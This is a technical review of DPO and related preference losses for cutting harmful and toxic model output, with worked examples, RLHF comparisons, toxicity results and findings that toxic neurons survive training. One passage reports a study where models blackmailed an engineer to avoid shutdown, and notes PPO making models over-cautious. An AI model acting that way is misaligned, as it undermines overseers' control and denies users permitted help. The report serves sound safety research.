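After some training, the preferred response has gained 2 in log-probability and the dispreferred one has lost 16. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−16) = −1.6, which makes the margin 1.8. Since σ(1.8) is 0.858, the loss has fallen to 0.153.

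The good response is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the harmful one is about 9 million times less likely. If the harmful response's drop of 16 in log-probability is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token's probability falls by only about 8%. The drop could also come almost entirely from one token, such as an opening "Sure". The DPO loss depends only on the responses' total log-probabilities, so it doesn't determine which tokens change.

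The loss also doesn't determine how much of the change comes from each response. The margin would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability fell by 2 and the dispreferred one's fell by 20. In practice, both probabilities often fall.

The harmful response in this example is also still more likely than the good one. Its log-probability is now −116, compared with −128 for the good response, so the model is about 160,000 times as likely to produce it. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, and the good response started out much less likely than the harmful one. This situation is common. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

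With a larger beta, the model can reach the same loss while moving less from the reference model. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate beta for each pair, describes beta as scaling the margin. A margin of 1.8 requires a gap of 18 between the two changes in log-probability when beta is 0.1, but only 3.6 when beta is 0.5.

### How the push fades

The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does. It gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and training moves the parameters a little way downhill. For one pair, the gradient is

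$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \; \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \; \big[ \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket contains two pushes, one raising the log-probability of the preferred response and one lowering that of the other. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) writes them as separate losses. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response and the second is the same thing in reverse on the dispreferred response, with one weight shared between them.

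That weight is σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong ranking of the pair. It is 0.5 at the start. In the worked example it has dropped to 0.14, so the pair now pushes the model less than a third as hard. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, such as one with a margin of −1.8, which has a weight of 0.86.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight also protects the quality of the text, since a naive version of the loss without it can make the language model degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training with an unweighted loss keeps pushing down the log-probability of the dispreferred response just as hard, long after the model has stopped producing that response.

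### When every label is certain

The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be a problem. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly only when the gap between their scores is infinite. The best model then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta, so the KL penalty no longer restrains it.

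Such certainty is normal in preference data because most pairs have a single hard label, which records a 100% preference even if only 80% of people would prefer the response. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the same flaw in terms of rewards, noting that DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and so can outweigh the penalty.

Soft labels from an AI judge are one remedy. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, which at a beta of 0.1 is a gap of 11 between the two responses' log-probability changes. A larger gap would raise the loss.

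Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), that sets a finite target for the gap between the two changes in log-probability, even for hard labels:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

With a beta of 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The gap in the worked example is 18, so its IPO loss is 169, higher than the untrained model's 25. Training with IPO would therefore reduce the gap.

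In toy experiments with three possible responses, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO put all its probability on the response that beat the others, however large they made beta, while IPO stayed near the reference model when beta was large. IPO's advantage hasn't clearly carried over to language models. Meng and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral 7B with each loss and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for length, the IPO models won 11.8% and 20.3% of the time, and the DPO models won 15.1% and 26.8%. That test measured general helpfulness, so it doesn't settle which loss is better at removing harm.

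IPO's fixed target also limits its ability to reorder a pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is the reference model's gap plus a constant. In the wifi example, the good response starts 30 behind, so an IPO model that hit its target exactly would still leave it 25 behind.

### Other contrastive losses

Several other losses keep the contrast between two kinds of response but change what they compare or when the push stops. Click is an early one, designed to keep models from producing toxic or repetitive text. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *CLICK*, used a margin on the total log-probabilities, with no reference model:

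$$L_{\text{Click}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Zheng and colleagues set γ to 20 for detoxification. The loss is zero once the non-toxic response is at least 20 ahead, and until then it pushes the two responses apart with constant strength. The wifi pair would start with a loss of 50 and still have a loss of 32 after the changes in the worked example, because Click requires the good response to become the more likely one. Zheng and colleagues also added an ordinary language-modelling loss on non-toxic text to preserve the model's general ability to write. SLiC-HF, another method from the same period, has nearly the same form.

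SimPO also has no reference model. Meng and colleagues argued that DPO's implicit reward doesn't match how the model generates text, because the reward depends on a reference model that isn't used in generation. They replaced this reward with the response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta, and required the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin. Without the averaging, the model drifted towards longer, worse responses. SimPO has no KL penalty, and relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point.

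Standard DPO treats a slightly rude response and a vicious one alike if each lost its comparison. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the margin, and the offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. The scores can come from a toxicity classifier, so the method suits pairs built by scoring responses separately. With an offset of 1, the loss in the worked example would be 0.371 instead of 0.153, and training on that pair would continue to change the model more. An offset of zero gives standard DPO.

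*Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2024) contrasts sets of paraphrases instead of single pairs. In one example, "That's a stupid plan" is contrasted with "Let's rethink this plan". For each sentence, a model writes several polite and several toxic versions, and the loss uses their perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Training moves the perplexities of the polite versions towards their average and those of the toxic versions away from that average.

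Klein and Nabi want to make the model less likely to generate toxic text, but their loss measures only distance from the average, in either direction. If a toxic version started out more likely than the polite ones, the loss could make it even more likely.

| Loss | What it compares | Reference model | When the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues | Change in each log-probability, times beta | Yes | Fades but never stops |
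| Click, from Zheng and colleagues | Total log-probabilities | No | At a fixed lead for the preferred response |
| IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | Change in each log-probability | Yes | At a gap of 1/(2β), then reverses |
| SimPO, from Meng and colleagues | Average log-probability per token | No | Fades beyond a set margin |
| DPO with an offset, from Amini and colleagues | Same as DPO, less an offset | Yes | Fades later for pairs with a large difference in score |
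| Contrastive perplexity, from Klein and Nabi | Each perplexity's distance from the polite average | No | Fades as toxic versions move away |

### Where RLHF makes the contrast

RLHF and DPO are both contrastive and can use the same pairs. In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the pairs, and the language model learns from the reward model's scores of its own responses. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, using a contrastive loss.

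The two methods therefore train on different text. Reinforcement learning samples new responses throughout training, so if the model finds a new way to be harmful, the reward model can give those responses a low score. Standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs. If another model wrote them, they may include harmful responses that the model being trained would rarely give, and omit ones that it would. When their pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their starting model on the preferred responses to narrow this gap. Online versions of DPO go further by generating new pairs during training, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

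A reward model can also score answers to prompts that have no labels, which lets reinforcement learning use a much wider range of prompts. This helps only if the scores remain sensible on unfamiliar text, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list among the main assumptions behind RLHF. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning can use any reward, including a program that checks whether an answer is correct, whereas DPO needs preference data.

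In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the model is currently writing, so drift towards strange text lowers the reward as soon as such text appears in the samples. DPO has no separate penalty. Its loss uses the reference model only on the two responses in each pair, so it does not constrain the probability of any other response. Even for those two, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities and not how far each one moves.

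*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The only training pair prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second has a probability of zero, even if the model gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. RLHF with PPO couldn't favor the third response this way, because its optimal model multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor, which leaves the third at zero.

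This example is limited evidence because its reference model gives the third response zero probability. Rafailov and colleagues' proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability, as language models do. If the third response had even a tiny probability, PPO could also favour it if the reward model, which has no data on that response, scored it very highly. Xu and colleagues themselves show that DPO can reach any solution that PPO finds by exploiting a flawed reward model.

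Their small simulation is better evidence of a practical difference. It had eight prompts and eight responses, and the pairs covered only some of the combinations. Both DPO and the reward model overvalued some responses that the pairs didn't cover, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses unlikely because the penalty applied to them directly.

Underfitting in the reward model may even help. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit their data, so they never learn the infinite score gaps needed to fit hard labels exactly. The language model then trains on moderate scores, and the KL penalty still constrains it. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this regularizing effect.

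DPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer models and less computation than RLHF with PPO. PPO usually involves four models: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates the expected reward for comparison with the reward a response actually gets. The reward model is often as large as the language model, and generating responses during training takes further computation. Liu and colleagues describe newer algorithms, such as GRPO, that do without the critic. DPO needs only the language model and the reference model. Because the pairs are fixed and the reference model is frozen, a developer can compute the reference probabilities once and then unload the reference model.

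DPO is also usually more stable than reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to its settings. Rafailov and colleagues reported good results from DPO with almost no tuning. But when Meng and colleagues compared DPO with eight other losses that train on fixed preference data, they found that tuning was crucial for all of them.

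## How much harmful output does it remove, and how does it compare with human feedback?

Training on AI-judged pairs often cuts a model's harmful output by about half but rarely eliminates it. In the cleanest early comparison with human feedback, the model trained on AI labels gave half as many harmful responses as the one trained on human labels. Results vary a lot with the model, the pairs and the test.

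Researchers also measure harm in different ways, and the results can't be converted from one measure to another. Some ask people to mark each response as harmless or harmful, and report the share marked harmless. Others ask people which of two models gave the less harmful response. This ranks the models but doesn't show how harmful either one is. Studies of dangerous requests usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer. Studies of toxic text use a classifier and report its average score or the share of responses it flags.

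### AI labels against human labels

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that models trained with AI harmlessness labels were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human labels. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters by having crowdworkers talk to two at once and pick the better response at each turn. They then converted 8,135 choices about harmlessness into Elo scores, on which the models trained with AI labels did significantly better. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

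Part of that lead comes from how the crowdworkers treated evasion. In the test, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human-feedback model was trained on earlier labels, from workers who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasive replies. Its harmlessness score declined late in training, which Bai and colleagues attributed to growing evasiveness. The AI-feedback model also started from a model already fine-tuned on harmless revisions, while the human-feedback model started from a pretrained one.

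Bai and colleagues also used a measure that didn't penalise evasion. They trained a language model to predict the harmfulness score, from 0 to 4, that crowdworkers would give a conversation, and used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On this scale, human feedback and AI feedback both made the model steadily less harmful, while a model trained only to be helpful became more harmful.

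*RLAIF vs. RLHF* offers a cleaner comparison, because its two models differed only in whether people or an AI had labelled the pairs. The Google researchers trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small and used the much larger PaLM 2 Large as the AI judge. People then marked each model's responses as harmless or harmful.

| Training | Harmless responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 64% | 36% |
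| Human feedback | 76% | 24% |
| AI feedback | 88% | 12% |

The gap between human and AI feedback was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. With the best prompt, the judge's labels matched the human labels on 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. The human labels came from the dataset in which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed only about 63% of the time, so noise in those labels could well explain the gap. The crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies is a less likely cause, since those replies count as harmless.

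The result therefore shows only that a strong AI judge did better than one noisy set of human labels. Careful raters with a detailed rubric might still match or beat the judge, and the Google researchers recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

A harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, the two kinds of feedback worked about equally well. People preferred the AI-feedback model to the fine-tuned baseline 63% of the time, and they preferred the human-feedback model to that baseline 64% of the time.

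The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue, but that a biased or overconfident judge can distort what the model learns. In *HRLAIF* (2024), for example, people preferred a model's responses more often in direct comparisons after it had basic training with AI feedback, but the share of responses that satisfied them fell by 4.58%. The judge had been poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on some kinds of task. A version with more reliable labels for those tasks raised satisfaction by 2.08%.

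### What a weak judge does

PaLM 2 Large was a capable judge for its time, and experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much the judge's capability matters. They trained LLaMA-7B on pairs from opposed prompts and compared it with the original model, the same model trained with an AI judge's labels, and the same model fine-tuned on only the responses to the harmless prompts. They ran the experiments twice, once with LLaMA-7B writing the responses and acting as the judge, and once with LLaMA-30B in both roles.

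People compared 200 pairs of responses for harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 8. Each cell in the first two columns below gives the average score for the opposed-prompts model and then for the model it was compared with. The two scores add up to 9, so a tie is 4.5 each. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the opposed-prompts model in 1,000 comparisons.

| Rival | People, 7B data | People, 30B data | GPT-4, 7B data | GPT-4, 30B data |
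|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA-7B | 5.44 to 3.56 | 5.59 to 3.41 | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| Trained with an AI judge | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Fine-tuned on good responses only | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.80 to 4.20 | 69.7% | 64.5% |

With the 7B judge, the judge-trained model lost by slightly more than the original model did. This indirect comparison suggests that the training did not reduce harmful output and may have increased it. That would fit with the reward model agreeing with crowdworkers on only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs. With the 30B judge, most of the deficit disappeared.

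The bottom row weakens the case for contrastive training in general. People saw almost no difference in harmlessness between the model trained on 7B pairs and the one that only imitated the good halves of those pairs. GPT-4's ratings did show a difference, and so did people's ratings with the 30B data, though a smaller one. The bad examples seem to have helped, but most of the improvement over the original model may have come from the good ones. Yang and colleagues didn't include a model trained on human labels, so their results can't be compared with RLHF.

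### Dangerous requests after DPO

Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on Llama 3-8B in *Constitution or Collapse?*, using DPO instead of PPO. Zhang fine-tuned the model on general instructions and then on about 10,000 of its own revised answers. GPT-4o judged pairs of the resulting model's answers, and Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs to train the final model with DPO.

The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, the share of its harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully, fell from 71% to 42%, but the model also became somewhat less helpful. Zhang describes this drop of 29 percentage points as a 40.8% reduction, measured relative to the original 71%.

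We can't attribute the whole drop to DPO, because the 71% was measured before the model was fine-tuned on revisions, and Zhang gives no score for the model between that fine-tuning and DPO. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on revisions alone made a model less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness, so it probably accounts for some of Zhang's 29-point drop too.

One of Zhang's examples suggests why the model might have learned less in the later stage. A user asks which bank robbers were most effective at getting away with it. One answer apologises and says the question would take too much research, and the other explains that bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o picked the apology. Neither answer would help someone rob a bank, so the model couldn't learn much about avoiding harm from the label. Pairs like this become more common as the model that writes them improves.

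The safety of the trained model depends heavily on the starting model, even when the pairs and the loss are the same. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes DPO training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, with the safer response in each pair as the preferred one. The researchers tested the trained models on 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the responses. Mistral 7B responded safely to 45.2% of the instructions and Llama 3 8B to 78.3%.

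The researchers also tried a modified method, POET, which concentrates training on the start of each response. It raised Mistral's safety rate to 82.1% and Llama's to 87.3%. Their explanation is that safe and unsafe responses usually diverge in the first few words, where the model either refuses or begins to comply. Standard DPO can lower its loss by changing words much later, after the model has begun to comply, but those changes are unnecessary if the model refuses at the start.

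### Toxic text after DPO

Experiments on insults and slurs give more consistent results. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They had it continue each of a set of Wikipedia sentences twice, once normally and once with a toxicity classifier steering it towards abuse. This produced 24,576 pairs without a judge, and the model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 of them. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of pairs to train GPT-2 Medium and Google's Gemma-2B.

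Both teams tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, many of which are likely to lead to toxic continuations. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a method closer to ordinary AI feedback. They sampled five responses from Gemma-3-1B to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments and had a classifier pick the least and most toxic response to each comment. They trained on 70% of the resulting pairs and reported the share of responses that the classifier flagged.

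| Experiment | Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 0.208 | 54% |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 0.513 | 0.224 | 56% |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 0.486 | 0.244 | 50% |
| Wehner and Fritz | Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 0.11 | 52% |

The evidence for this close agreement is weak. Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and tested it on 100 comments, so the reduction they report amounts to 12 toxic responses. The same classifier chose the training pairs and flagged the toxic responses, which may overstate the method's benefit, because the model could have learned to write toxic responses that the classifier misses.

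All these models were also small and had no earlier safety training. Wehner and Fritz avoided the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-1B because it rarely gave toxic responses. A developer who starts from such a model has little toxicity to remove, so the model's responses to dangerous requests are a more useful test.

### Why an offset helped where plain DPO failed

Plain DPO doesn't always halve toxicity. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, on pairs of its own responses to 10,000 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Scores from a hate-speech classifier determined which response in each pair was preferred. With 8,000 or 9,000 of the pairs, plain DPO left toxicity close to its starting level, while DPO with an offset cut it almost in half.

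They tried several values of beta and plotted toxicity against how far each model had moved from the original. In these two settings, the offset version produced all of the best trade-offs between low toxicity and little movement. With 10,000 pairs, it produced only 57% of them.

In this experiment, the offset was the logarithm of the difference d between the two responses' scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - \log d\big)$$

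The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. For any pair whose scores differ by less than 1, this offset therefore relaxes the demand on the preferred response, and it relaxes it most for pairs that are nearly tied. The effect is easiest to see in the weight that each pair has at the start of training, when the margin is zero. Under plain DPO the weight is 0.5 for every pair. With the offset it is

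$$\sigma(\log d) = \frac{d}{1 + d}$$

A pair whose scores differ by 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.47, close to the plain DPO value. The starting weight falls to 0.09 at a difference of 0.1 and to 0.01 at a difference of 0.01, so near-ties have almost no effect on training.

This suggests why plain DPO struggled. Many of the pairs were probably near-ties with noisy labels, and plain DPO initially gives those as much weight as clear pairs. With a limited number of pairs, the arbitrary updates from near-ties could outweigh the useful ones, but they would tend to cancel out with more pairs.

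Amini and colleagues didn't test this explanation on toxicity, but they compared three forms of offset on another task, steering a model towards positive movie reviews. All three beat plain DPO. The logarithmic form reached a given level of positive sentiment while moving the model less than half as far from the original as the raw score difference did. The raw difference is never negative, so an offset can help without relaxing the requirement for close pairs. All three forms set a stricter requirement for clear pairs than for close ones.

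It is still odd that 1,000 extra pairs make plain DPO competitive again. Such a sharp change may reflect the training settings as much as the loss, so the result is weak evidence that DPO needs 10,000 pairs in general.

### DPO against PPO

Zhang's experiment can't show whether DPO or PPO removes more harmful output, because Zhang changed the algorithm and also used a model less than a sixth the size of Bai and colleagues'. A fair test would use the same model and preferences and change only the algorithm.

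*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) comes close to this. The method trains one copy of a model towards a quality such as harmlessness and another copy away from it. The difference between the two copies' parameters is a "preference vector", which a developer can add to a model to strengthen that quality. The researchers built these vectors with DPO and then repeated the process with PPO.

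The PPO vectors balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better, but they tended to make the model over-cautious, which the DPO vectors did not.

PPO was also much less repeatable. The researchers trained LLaMA-3.1-8B three times from different random seeds and measured how similar the resulting vectors were, with 1 meaning they pointed in the same direction. For helpfulness, the similarity was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. They think PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward model's scores. Two PPO runs may therefore produce quite different models, so a single safety score is less trustworthy for PPO than for DPO.

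I don't think this result shows that either algorithm is better, because the experiment tested models built by adding vectors, and ordinary PPO or DPO models might compare differently. The over-caution is consistent with how PPO works. If the reward model scores refusals highly, PPO can find more of them in its fresh samples, while DPO trains only on the refusals in its pairs.

### What changes inside the model

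Lee and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-2 Medium to find out whether toxicity falls because the model loses the ability to write abuse or because it keeps the ability but stops using it.

As GPT-2 Medium processes a text, it keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and updates the list in each of its 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons that can add to the list. A neuron has a key, which determines how strongly it responds to the current numbers, and a value, which is what it adds when it responds. Some values make the model more likely to output particular words.

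To find the neurons involved in toxicity, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether a text is toxic, with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the probe, and found that several of them promote swear words and insults. Subtracting a toxic direction from the last layer cut average toxicity from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the direction, so these directions help cause toxic output and aren't just correlated with it.

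These neurons were still there after DPO. Every set of parameters in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, meaning its direction had barely changed. The toxic neurons' values would still have promoted the same insults, but the neurons activated less often.

The cause was many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an expletive, while the trained model continued with "work" and then described itself as a fan.

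Most of the neuron values in the layers before the toxic neurons moved in the opposite direction to the overall shift. Lee and colleagues traced this to GPT-2's design, in which a neuron that isn't responding to a text has an activation slightly below zero. The model multiplies each neuron's value by its activation, so the negative activation reverses the change, and thousands of idle neurons push the residual stream in the direction of the overall shift. Because each neuron changes so little, the model's other behaviour stays mostly intact. Lee and colleagues suspect that training favours this kind of solution because the pull towards the reference model discourages large changes.

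They also checked the explanation by strengthening the response of seven toxic neurons in the trained model. Average toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, almost exactly the original level, because DPO had taught the model to avoid activating its toxic neurons but had not removed them.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. In GPT-2 Small, DPO made small changes to the model's internal state, spread over many layers and tokens. Their own method, REPO, trains the model until a classifier can no longer use that state to distinguish toxic from harmless text. REPO's changes were larger and fell mainly on the toxic words in the later layers. Immediately after training, the two methods had reduced toxicity by similar amounts. Toxicity was 0.224 with DPO and 0.206 with REPO in GPT-2 Medium, and 0.244 and 0.215 in Gemma-2B. Further training partly reversed DPO's reduction.

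Probes can also still partly detect toxicity from a model's internal features after DPO. Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on Gemma-3-1B after preference training and measured how reliably they ranked toxic responses above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new probes scored 0.770 when a text classifier had chosen the training pairs and 0.926 when a probe had chosen them, although the model trained on the probe's pairs was slightly more toxic, with a rate of 0.14 instead of 0.11. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences helps preserve the internal features that the probe reads. Each condition had a single training run, so the difference could partly be chance.

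These studies cover toxic language in models of at most about two billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to how a large model handles a dangerous request. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a model with a low toxicity score or attack success rate has lost the ability to produce harmful output.

### Carrying over to new situations

Preference training is useful only if it affects prompts that aren't in the training pairs, and the toxicity experiments show that it can. The pairs from Lee and colleagues began with Wikipedia sentences, which rarely invite abuse, yet training on them also reduced toxicity on openings chosen to provoke it. In the experiments by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, toxicity fell by a larger percentage on such openings than on text like the training pairs. For Gemma-2B, it fell by 50% on RealToxicityPrompts and by 30% on the more familiar text.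 Zhang's result also involves some transfer, since the training questions came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and the test requests from HEx-PHI.

In each case, though, the test called for the same behaviour as the training, either avoiding abuse or declining to help with something harmful. Other situations differ more from the training, such as those in which the model is acting on its own and nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied whether training carries over to such situations. They looked at alignment training more broadly, including training on documents and stories, so their results are only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

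In an earlier Anthropic study, models from several developers faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Starting from that study, Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of preventing this behaviour in older Claude models. Training a model on cases that closely resembled the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked much better and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to nearly zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

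If preference pairs behave the same way, a developer could lower the attack success rate on a benchmark by training on similar requests, while changing little else about the model's behavior. A test unlike the training pairs would give much better evidence that the model had become less harmful.

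## Does the text become less fluent?

Training a model to avoid toxic text usually seems to make it slightly less fluent. Perplexity, the usual proxy for fluency, got worse by 1% and 8% in the two clearest tests on ordinary text. On text the models wrote themselves, the change ranged from 10% better to more than twice as bad, but those figures are harder to interpret. Unreadable text appears mainly when researchers steer a model very hard or train it only on what to avoid.

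### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Klein and Nabi define it for a text x of M tokens as

$$\phi(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30, which average −1.30, and exp(1.30) is about 3.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be 17.1, so a single odd word can dominate the score of a short text.

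Perplexity depends on which model predicts the text and how that model divides it into tokens. Text with a perplexity of 5 in one study may therefore be less fluent than text with a perplexity of 20 in another, so perplexity is mainly useful for comparisons within a study.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Some generate text with the trained model, then use another model, usually a larger one, to calculate the text's perplexity. Others measure how well the trained model predicts text written by people, often Wikipedia articles from a collection called WikiText.

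### How both versions mislead

Output perplexity is lower for predictable text, even when the text is bad. Once a text has repeated the same sentence three times, a language model assigns a high probability to a fourth repetition. If it gives every token in the loop a probability of 0.95, the loop has a perplexity of about 1.05, which is lower than good prose would score.

Good text can also have high perplexity because it contains something unexpected. When Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue gloomy openings cheerfully, and cheerful ones gloomily, its output had higher perplexity than that of some rival methods. They thought the scoring model had given the text a low probability because of the change of mood. Human raters found the text about as fluent as the rivals'. A polite reply to an abusive message could raise perplexity for the same reason.

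The settings used to generate the text also affect its perplexity. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) compared several ways of steering a model while it writes. On toxic prompts, the unsteered model's output had a perplexity of 62.9, compared with 26.6 for one steering method, FUDGE. The lower score suggests far more fluent text, but Pei and colleagues attribute it to FUDGE's choosing only among the 100 most probable tokens at each step, while the other methods could choose any token.

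Perplexity on ordinary text avoids these problems because it isn't computed from the model's output, but it can therefore miss flaws in that output. The model predicts each token from the human writing before it and never has to continue from its own mistakes, so a model that constantly repeats itself when generating text can still score well.

In a separate experiment on repetition, Zheng and colleagues found that the model with the better perplexity wrote text that human raters judged less fluent. They compared their method, Click, with an earlier one, SimCTG, using versions of GPT-2 Base that always picked the most probable next token. The SimCTG model had the better perplexity on Wikipedia text, 23.8 against 31.8, but 67% of the two-token sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 20% for the Click model. Human raters judged Click's text more fluent 60% of the time and SimCTG's 7%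 of the time.

### Distinct phrases and ratings

Counting distinct n-grams is a simple way to catch loops. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the number of words in the text. "Have a great day have a great day" has eight words but only four different two-word sequences, so it scores 0.5. Eight words with no repetition would score 0.88. Eight random words would also score about 0.88, so the count is useful only alongside a measure that detects nonsense.

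Human raters can notice loops and nonsense, but they often disagree. In Zheng and colleagues' detoxification experiment, three people judged each comparison, and their fluency judgments had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

AI ratings are cheaper than human ones, but the two don't always match. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B away from toxic text on three datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rate the output's coherence and linguistic quality on a three-point scale. Its average rating across the datasets was 1.46 both before and after steering. When two people rated 60 sampled outputs, their rating fell slightly, from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. With so few outputs, the decline could be noise, so this doesn't show which ratings were right.

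### Toxicity and perplexity together

Four studies give both toxicity and perplexity before and after contrastive training. Three of them appeared earlier in this report. In the fourth, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), each model made its own preference pairs. The model first listed words that often appeared in its own toxic output, such as "stupid" and "lazy". Whenever it used a listed word while continuing a prompt, it judged whether the text so far was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. The rewrite became the preferred response and the original the dispreferred one. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

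| Study | Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Text scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 0.208 | 21.7 | 23.3 | Wikipedia |
| Klein and Nabi | Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 4.3% | 7.20 | 7.27 | Wikipedia |
| Zheng and colleagues | BlenderBot 365M | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5.23 | 6.48 | Own output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% | 1.85 | 4.44 | Own output |
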